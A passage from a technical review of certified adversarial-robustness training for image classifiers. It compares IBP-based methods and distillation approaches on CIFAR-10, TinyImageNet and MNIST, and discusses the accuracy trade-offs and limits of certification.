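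Certified accuracy reported alone can hide a loss of ordinary accuracy, so Kaulen and colleagues searched for each method's Pareto front, the set of configurations for which neither accuracy can rise without the other falling. They tried 300 configurations per method and benchmark and found many that beat published results on both measures. For each method, they list two configurations for comparison with earlier work, and the table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy. Each cell gives certified accuracy, then ordinary accuracy, in per cent.

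| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 55.99 / 69.18 | 35.35 / 50.98 | 21.60 / 32.12 |
| CROWN-IBP | 60.94 / 76.33 | 34.41 / 52.47 | 22.20 / 30.82 |
| SABR | 64.44 / 80.15 | 34.96 / 54.93 | 28.86 / 40.61 |
| MTL-IBP | 64.54 / 79.87 | 35.27 / 54.18 | 30.67 / 39.75 |

Older methods gained a lot from this search. CROWN-IBP's accuracy at 2/255 rose over its CTBENCH result by almost nine points for ordinary accuracy and almost four for certified accuracy. Part of the gain came from restoring the gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the bound-based loss, which later work had dropped as unnecessary. At the smaller radii, SABR tended to do better when ordinary accuracy was the priority, and MTL-IBP tended to do better when certified accuracy was.

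Another weakness of all these figures is that researchers commonly choose the training settings that do best on the test set itself. Kaulen and colleagues did this to make their results comparable, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search using a fifth of the training images as a held-out validation set. At ε = 2/255, every front they found this way was strictly worse on the test set, and at 8/255 almost every one was. Part of the difference may come from having less training data, if the final networks were trained without the held-out images. Even so, published certified accuracies are probably somewhat higher than the same networks would achieve on new images.

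### The best results of 2025 and 2026

The contest networks from 2026, which Kaulen trained with MTL-IBP, have some of the highest certified accuracies reported for these benchmarks. The standard CNN-7 reached 66.04% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, 1.5 percentage points more than the best result in the table above. On TinyImageNet, both contest networks scored below the 30.67% that Kaulen and colleagues reported.

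Certified accuracy at ε = 8/255 has improved little recently. The best contest network reaches 35.49%, about half a percentage point more than Shi and colleagues' 2021 IBP network. Gowal and colleagues had reached about 32% in 2018. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that performance at large radii has stalled, and that results on MNIST at ε = 0.3 have probably reached the limit of IBP-based training.

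Two methods from 2026 use distillation to try to transfer some of the accuracy of adversarially trained networks. In distillation, one network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs or internal values of another (the teacher). De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, adversarially trains a teacher with the student's architecture, then adds a term to the student's loss that pulls its last hidden layer towards the teacher's. The main version, CC-Dist, builds on CC-IBP and also applies CC-IBP's mixture of attack results and IBP bounds to this extra term. The students were easier to certify than their teachers, and De Palma reports significantly better combinations of certified and ordinary accuracy on image benchmarks.

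AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, uses the teacher's output probabilities instead. Its loss is

(1 − w)·KL(P_teacher(x⁰) ‖ P_student(x′)) + w·V,

where x′ is the input that an attack on the student finds, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The first term is equivalent to adversarial training in which the teacher's probabilities replace the single correct label. An image that the teacher considers 70% cat and 30% dog therefore keeps both values as the student's target. The IBP term does not involve the teacher at all.

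Melis and colleagues report state-of-the-art certified accuracy on several benchmarks and a gain of up to 5.40 percentage points over matching hidden layers in the same setup. Given the CTBENCH results, small improvements like these need confirmation from an independent comparison in which every method is tuned equally carefully.

More training data may also raise certified accuracy. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reviews networks whose architecture limits how fast their outputs can change, so they can be certified without a search. Adding artificially generated images to the training set raised their certified accuracy by up to 8 points. The review cites CIFAR-10 measurements in which each doubling of the training set added about 5%.

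### The cost in ordinary accuracy

On CIFAR-10, training a network for certification lowers its accuracy on unchanged test images. Mao and colleagues report that a CNN-7 with ordinary training classifies 91.27% of these images correctly. The contest's standard CNN-7 scores 83.54% when trained for ε = 2/255 and 57.19% when trained for 8/255, where about a third of the images can be certified. On TinyImageNet, accuracy falls from 47.96% to 41.21%. The drop is much smaller on MNIST at ε = 0.1, where MTL-IBP certifies 98.37% of images and ordinary accuracy falls from 99.50% to 99.18%.

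Adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy less than certified training does. In CTBENCH, a CNN-7 trained on PGD attacks at ε = 8/255 had an ordinary accuracy of 78.71%. Its accuracy under attack was 35.93%, which is an upper limit on its true robust accuracy. The network trained with MTL-IBP had a certified accuracy of 35.41% at the same radius, so it is provably almost as robust as the PGD network could be. Training with EDAC gave a higher upper limit of 42.48%. At 2/255, adversarial training might be considerably more robust, with an upper limit of 72.41% compared with a certified accuracy of 64.41% for MTL-IBP.

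Far larger adversarially trained networks do much better under attack. *Lipschitz Thinking* gives the record on CIFAR-10 as 74% robust accuracy, from a network trained on 300 million generated images with more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. This figure is an uncertified upper limit that a stronger attack could lower, and it does not show how a certified network of similar size would perform. The same work predicts that reaching the expected ceiling of about 90% would take around 10^30 operations, roughly a billion times as many.

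Whether to use certified training depends on the application. A user who needs the correct class on ordinary images and faces no attacker would choose the network with 91% accuracy. A proof of robustness may be worth losing several points of accuracy when a wrong answer is dangerous and the system can refer uncertified inputs to a person. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, however, such a system would refer most inputs.

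### What a certified accuracy covers

A certified accuracy of 66.04% means that the verifier proved 6,604 of 10,000 test boxes free of counterexamples. For new images from the same source, this figure is only an estimate. Its margin of error from random sampling of test images is about 0.9 percentage points at 95% confidence, which does not account for any tuning on the test set. Certifying a new image requires a new query. If the image's label is unknown, the query can prove that the predicted class stays the same throughout the box, but not that the class is correct.

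Certified networks tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues compared six certified networks on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and found 452 images that none of them could certify. If the networks had failed independently, there would have been almost no such images, and all six would have certified 6,816 images rather than the 9,180 observed. Some images seem to be difficult for every method, so running several certified networks and accepting an input when any one of them certifies it would help less than their separate accuracies suggest.

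Certified accuracy is also specific to a radius. A network certified at ε = 8/255 has at least the same certified accuracy at 2/255, but its certified accuracy at 10/255 could be much lower. Training for one radius usually sacrifices performance at others. A fair comparison therefore has to use the same test radius for every network, though the training radii may differ. Kaulen and colleagues found that training on boxes somewhat larger than the test boxes often raised certified accuracy.

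An L-infinity certificate does not cover changes outside the box. Mao and colleagues tested certified networks on MNIST-C, a version of MNIST with 15 kinds of corruption not seen in training. Certified training often gave higher accuracy than ordinary training, but it lowered accuracy on some corruptions, including brightness. Networks with higher certified accuracy did not consistently do better on the corrupted images.

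Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. Its guarantee holds only with a chosen statistical confidence, and it works best for Euclidean balls.
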